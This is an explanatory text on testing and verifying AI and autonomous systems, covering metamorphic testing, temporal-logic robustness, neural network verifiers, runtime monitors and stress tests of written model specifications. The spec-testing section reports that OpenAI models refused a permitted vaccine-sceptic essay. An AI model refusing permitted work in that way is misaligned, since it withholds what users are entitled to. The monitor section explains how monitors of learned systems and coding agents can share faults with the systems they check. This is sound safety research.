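Suppose that in a driving simulation, a pedestrian in a white coat steps into the road in daylight, and the car starts braking 30 metres away. The tester changes the coat to grey and runs the scene again. The colour should make almost no difference, so the tester allows a difference of two metres. If the car now starts braking at 12 metres, it has failed the test. The tester can conclude that at least one of the two responses was wrong without knowing the right braking point.

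Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give an example in which a 2023 version of GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It correctly answered that a sentence about a man playing did not establish that he was performing, since he could have been playing at home. When the researchers paraphrased the input, it answered that the conclusion did follow. A paraphrase should not change the answer, so the two different answers showed that one was wrong, even though neither input had a label.

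A metamorphic test can also expose a mistake that many programs share. In the repeat of the anti-missile experiment, many coding agents checked whether three points fit inside a circle by computing the circle that passes through all three. A test could start with the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) and move the middle one to (1, 0.05), which lies inside the original triangle, so any circle that contains the old points also contains the new ones. But the circle through the points grows from a radius of 5.05 to about 10.03, so a program with this mistake will report that the old points fit inside a circle of radius 6 and the new ones do not. Each program with the mistake would fail this test on its own, even though a vote among them would miss it.

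Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier research, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average. The researchers read 937 of the violations and judged about 60% to be real errors. Most of the false alarms came from the method's limits with language. For instance, replacing a word with a supposed synonym can change what a sentence means.

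One relation in the collection is the rerun test, which repeats the same input and requires the same answer. A tester should apply it before trusting any other relation, because a model whose answers vary from run to run will sometimes violate a relation by chance. Cho and colleagues found that this variation was not a major concern in their tests.

A metamorphic test that requires the output to stay the same misses errors that occur both before and after the input is changed. A detector that never recognises wheelchair users will miss them whatever coat they wear, so it passes a test that changes only the coat. Testers can catch this fault with a relation in which the output must change, such as adding a wheelchair user to an empty crossing and requiring the car to slow down.

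### Requirements over time

Many requirements for a car or a robot concern a whole sequence of events. *Signal temporal logic* is a notation for stating them precisely enough for a computer to check. Let d(t) be the distance in metres from the car to the nearest pedestrian at time t. The rule "stay at least two metres from any pedestrian" during a five-second simulation becomes

G₍₀,₅₎ (d(t) ≥ 2),

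where G, for "globally", means that the condition must be true at every moment from 0 to 5 seconds.

The computer can also measure by how much a run satisfied or broke the rule. At each moment, the margin is d(t) − 2. The margin for the whole run, called its *robustness*, is the smallest of these values, because one bad moment breaks an "always" rule.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
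| Distance (metres) | 9.0 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Margin (metres) | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The robustness of this run is 0.3 metres, so the car narrowly obeyed the rule. With only one measurement a second, it might still have come closer than two metres between measurements. As *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) explains, the sign of the robustness shows whether the run satisfied the formula, so a negative value means that the run broke the rule.

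A search can use this number to look for a violation. Suppose the pedestrian in the table walked at 1.2 metres per second. The search tries 1.4 and the robustness falls to 0.1, so it tries 1.6 and gets −0.2, which is a violation. A pass-or-fail test would have given the same result for the first two speeds, so it could not have guided the search towards faster walking. Real searches vary many things at once. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) states the general problem as finding a starting condition and a sequence of inputs that make the system violate the formula.

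The robustness margin often changes abruptly, or not at all, as the inputs change. It depends only on the worst moment of the run, so altering any other part may leave it unchanged. The search can then get stuck on a run with a small positive margin while a violation exists elsewhere. Minimising the margin also ignores how likely a violation is, whereas adaptive stress testing takes this into account.

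A car locked in a garage would satisfy the two-metre rule, so a specification also needs rules that require progress. The operator F ("finally", or "eventually") requires a condition to be true at some moment in a period. An engineer could use it to require the car to clear a crossing within 60 seconds. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) gives the margin for such a rule as the largest value during the period, since the condition only has to be true at one moment.

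### Proving a property of a neural network

A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists. *Formal verification* tries to prove that the network's output f(x) satisfies a stated condition for every input x in some set X, which can contain more images than anyone could test. A program called a *verifier* either proves the condition, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

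The difficulty comes from the activation functions. The most common one, ReLU, returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Everything else in a simple network is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, which standard methods handle easily.

Verifiers usually start by calculating how large and how small each neuron's value can be. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

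h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding these bounds puts y between 0 and 2, which is not enough to prove the requirement. But this calculation allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, which is impossible because one of them is always 0.

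The verifier can therefore split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, then h₁ is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every possible input, which proves the requirement that y never exceeds 1.

Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases a verifier has to check, so a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the limit on how large a network a verifier can handle. Practical verifiers avoid most of the splitting into cases by tightening the bounds until many neurons are provably always on or always off.

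*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of splits in another way. Its algorithm temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies, and splits a neuron into cases only when it has to (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026). This let it verify networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that uses 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. Its outputs determine which turn to advise. Because there are only five inputs, engineers can state requirements for whole ranges of input values, such as that the system must not advise a turn when the other aircraft is far away.

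### What verifiers can handle now

The 2017 runs took seconds to days per question, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The verifiers proved the property in 139 cases and found an input that violates it in the other 47.

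The table shows how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, did on those networks and on four sets of image classifiers.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Properties proved | Violations found | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
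| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled every question about VGG16, though some allowed changes to only a single pixel, but it failed on over a third of the questions about transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the design behind current language models, combine their inputs in ways that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the questions about them, had removed the easiest questions.

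*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) went further with GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It tried to certify that small changes to the numbers representing a text would not change the model's prediction of the next token. For changes of up to 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. The method widens its calculated bounds by a safety factor of 2. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%, but some of those certificates were wrong. The evidence that a factor of 2 is large enough comes from sampling, so the certificates are closer to well-tested claims than to proofs.

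Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that classified 83.5% of small colour photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the classification stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, classified only 57.2% of unaltered photographs correctly.

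Most of these proofs also cover very small sets of inputs. Nobody can write a formula for every photograph that contains a pedestrian, so engineers usually start from one photograph and prove that slight changes to it will not change the network's answer. One set of questions in the competition covers a robot's view of a room when its camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. Proving that a network handles this movement does not show how it will handle a different room.

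Another approach defines the images with a generator network. In one competition benchmark, the generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of the car ahead, and the network being verified estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks whole ranges of those five numbers. This covers much more varied pictures, but only ones the generator can produce, so the proof does not cover car transporters if the generator never learned to draw them.

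### Monitors that check during use

A full proof is often impractical, but a simple program called a *runtime monitor* may be able to check the system's situation and each action against a specification before the system acts. If the system is about to break a rule, the monitor switches to a simpler fallback, such as braking to a stop. Engineers can then treat the learned system as untrusted and verify only the monitor and the fallback, which may be a few hundred lines of ordinary code.

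The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can slow by 6 metres per second every second needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 3 metres. For the car to stop two metres from a stationary pedestrian, the monitor must trigger the brakes when the pedestrian is at least 23.75 metres away. If it waited until the distance was two metres, it could only record the violation.

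This protection depends on the monitor not sharing the fault. In the earlier trace, the simulator supplied the exact distance to the pedestrian, but on a road the distance has to come from sensor data. If the monitor takes it from the same neural network that drives the car, the monitor will also miss any pedestrian the network misses.

Suppose the learned system misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and a separate monitor misses 1% of all pedestrians. If their misses are independent, they both miss one pedestrian in a million. But if the monitor misses 60% of the pedestrians that the learned system misses, perhaps because both have trouble recognizing people in wheelchairs, they both miss 60 in a million. So engineers need to measure the monitor on cases where the main system failed, which are rare by design.

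A monitor that relies on the main system's perception can still catch decision errors. In the flood incident of April 2026, Waymo's software detected water that might be too deep, yet the car kept going. A rule against entering water the software had flagged would have stopped the car. The same rule would not stop a car that mistook deep water for wet asphalt.

The fallback also has to be safer than continuing. Braking to a stop is reasonable on a city street but dangerous in a freeway lane. If every car in a fleet uses the same fallback, one event can trigger it in many cars at once, much as the San Francisco blackout made many cars wait for remote staff. A monitor that is too sensitive can therefore cause common-mode failures itself.

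Monitors are harder to build for language models because few of the requirements for these models are exact. A program can stop a coding agent from deleting files outside its project folder, but it can't check whether a summary is fair. Developers can use another language model for such judgements, but that monitor may make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

### Testing a written specification

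Companies that develop language models write many of their requirements for them in ordinary prose. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. The companies use these documents in training and evaluation, so a contradiction in one can affect every model trained on it.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems by finding requests on which models disagree. They started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then used language models to turn random pairs of these values into requests that set one against the other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT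 costs.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The standard deviation of the scores measured disagreement. Over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

The team then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using a majority vote of three judge models. If all five models fail on a request despite answering very differently, there may be no answer that complies. All five failed on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found real conflicts. For example, under the Model Spec, models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions, but also to restrict information that could be dangerous. If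 a researcher asked for such information, any answer could break one of the two rules.

The judges were themselves an imperfect oracle. Each pair agreed on about 70% of answers, and agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the text. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the answer because everything in it was true, and another failed it for leaving out established science. OpenAI could use such cases to find wording that needs clarifying.

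Disagreement between models is therefore more useful for finding problems in a specification than agreement is for confirming an answer. But looking for disagreement misses problems that all the models resolve in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec, models should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreement to find unclear parts of a constitution for labelling conversations. It compares models from different companies, because models in one family may agree on an ambiguous passage only because they share a bias.

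In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examined the text of the August 2026 Model Spec instead of the models' behaviour. They divided it into 405 rules and sorted these into 32 groups by topic and level of authority. They compared only rules of equal authority, because the document already states which level prevails in a conflict. Claude Opus 5 then searched each group for contradictions. To report one, it had to describe a situation in which two rules applied, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

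This produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one, a user asks for comments on a piece of code and wants only the code back. If the code contains a syntax error, a rule against unrequested changes requires the model to leave it alone, but a rule that code should run requires the model to fix it. In another, a local law requires the model to omit some information and forbids it to disclose the omission, but the Model Spec requires the model to obey the law and to tell the user about anything omitted for legal reasons. Xie and colleagues reported all five to OpenAI, whose developers responded positively and began discussing them.

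The requirement for evidence removed many false alarms. Without it, the same model reported 221 contradictions in the same groups, and reviewers confirmed three of them. But the number of contradictions still in the document is unknown. Xie and colleagues ran the search five times on each group to reduce missed contradictions. Repeating the search helps find those that Opus 5 misses by chance, but not those it misses every time. The method also looks only for contradictions between two rules, so it would miss three rules that conflict only in combination.

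### Whether a proof removes systematic failure

If a sound verifier proves that an ACAS Xu network satisfies a property throughout a region of inputs, no input in that region can make the network or any copy of it violate the property, even an input that nobody thought to test. No amount of testing can guarantee this. For example, 10,000 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. If the developers retrain the network, they have to run the verifier again, but that may take minutes rather than millions of kilometres of test driving.

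The guarantee depends on the verifier being right, and verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect. The winner gave one such answer, and most of the others came from a single tool with a late bug. On the small transformers, a lower-ranked verifier reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. The α,β-CROWN team had removed most of the questions with known violations from this set, so it was unlikely to expose a false proof. The lower-ranked verifier gave ten incorrect answers on other questions. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to submit a written proof for each property they claim to have proved, which a separate program could check.

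The proof also concerns a mathematical model rather than the physical system. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on hardware that rounds. Other gaps between the model and the system can be larger. One set of questions in the competition is about whether a controller keeps a drone stable, but the drone in the proof is a small neural network trained to approximate a real drone's motion. The winner settled all 80 questions, yet where the approximation is poor, perhaps in strong wind, a proof of stability may not apply to the real drone.

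Even a correct proof about an accurate model covers only failures that break the specification:

failure rate = rate of failures that break the specification + rate of failures that satisfy it.

If its assumptions hold, a proof eliminates failures that violate the specification, but it doesn't reduce failures that the specification allows. If a car fails on 3 trips in 100,000, and on one of those trips it breaks no written rule, a proof can lower the failure rate to 1 in 100,000 at best.

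The two-metre rule shows how easily a specification can be wrong. It allows a car to pass a child at 100 km/h with 2.1 metres to spare, yet a car waiting at a crossing breaks it when someone walks past the front bumper. An engineer could exempt stationary cars and make the required distance grow with speed, but the new rule might stop a car from ever driving down a narrow street with people on the pavement.

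A wrong specification is a shared fault that can affect both the system and its safeguards. Developers may build several versions from it, test them against it, prove that they satisfy it and write a monitor to enforce it. The tests, proofs and monitor can all pass the system while it does something dangerous. In the German reactor experiment that Bishop reviewed, over half of the faults that remained after acceptance testing came from the specification.

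To find such gaps, engineers need judgements that do not come from the specification. Recordings of past incidents provide some, because people have already decided that something went wrong in them. For example, an engineer can check the recording of the empty Waymo entering the flooded road against every formula in the specification. If the drive satisfies them all, the specification is missing a rule about water.
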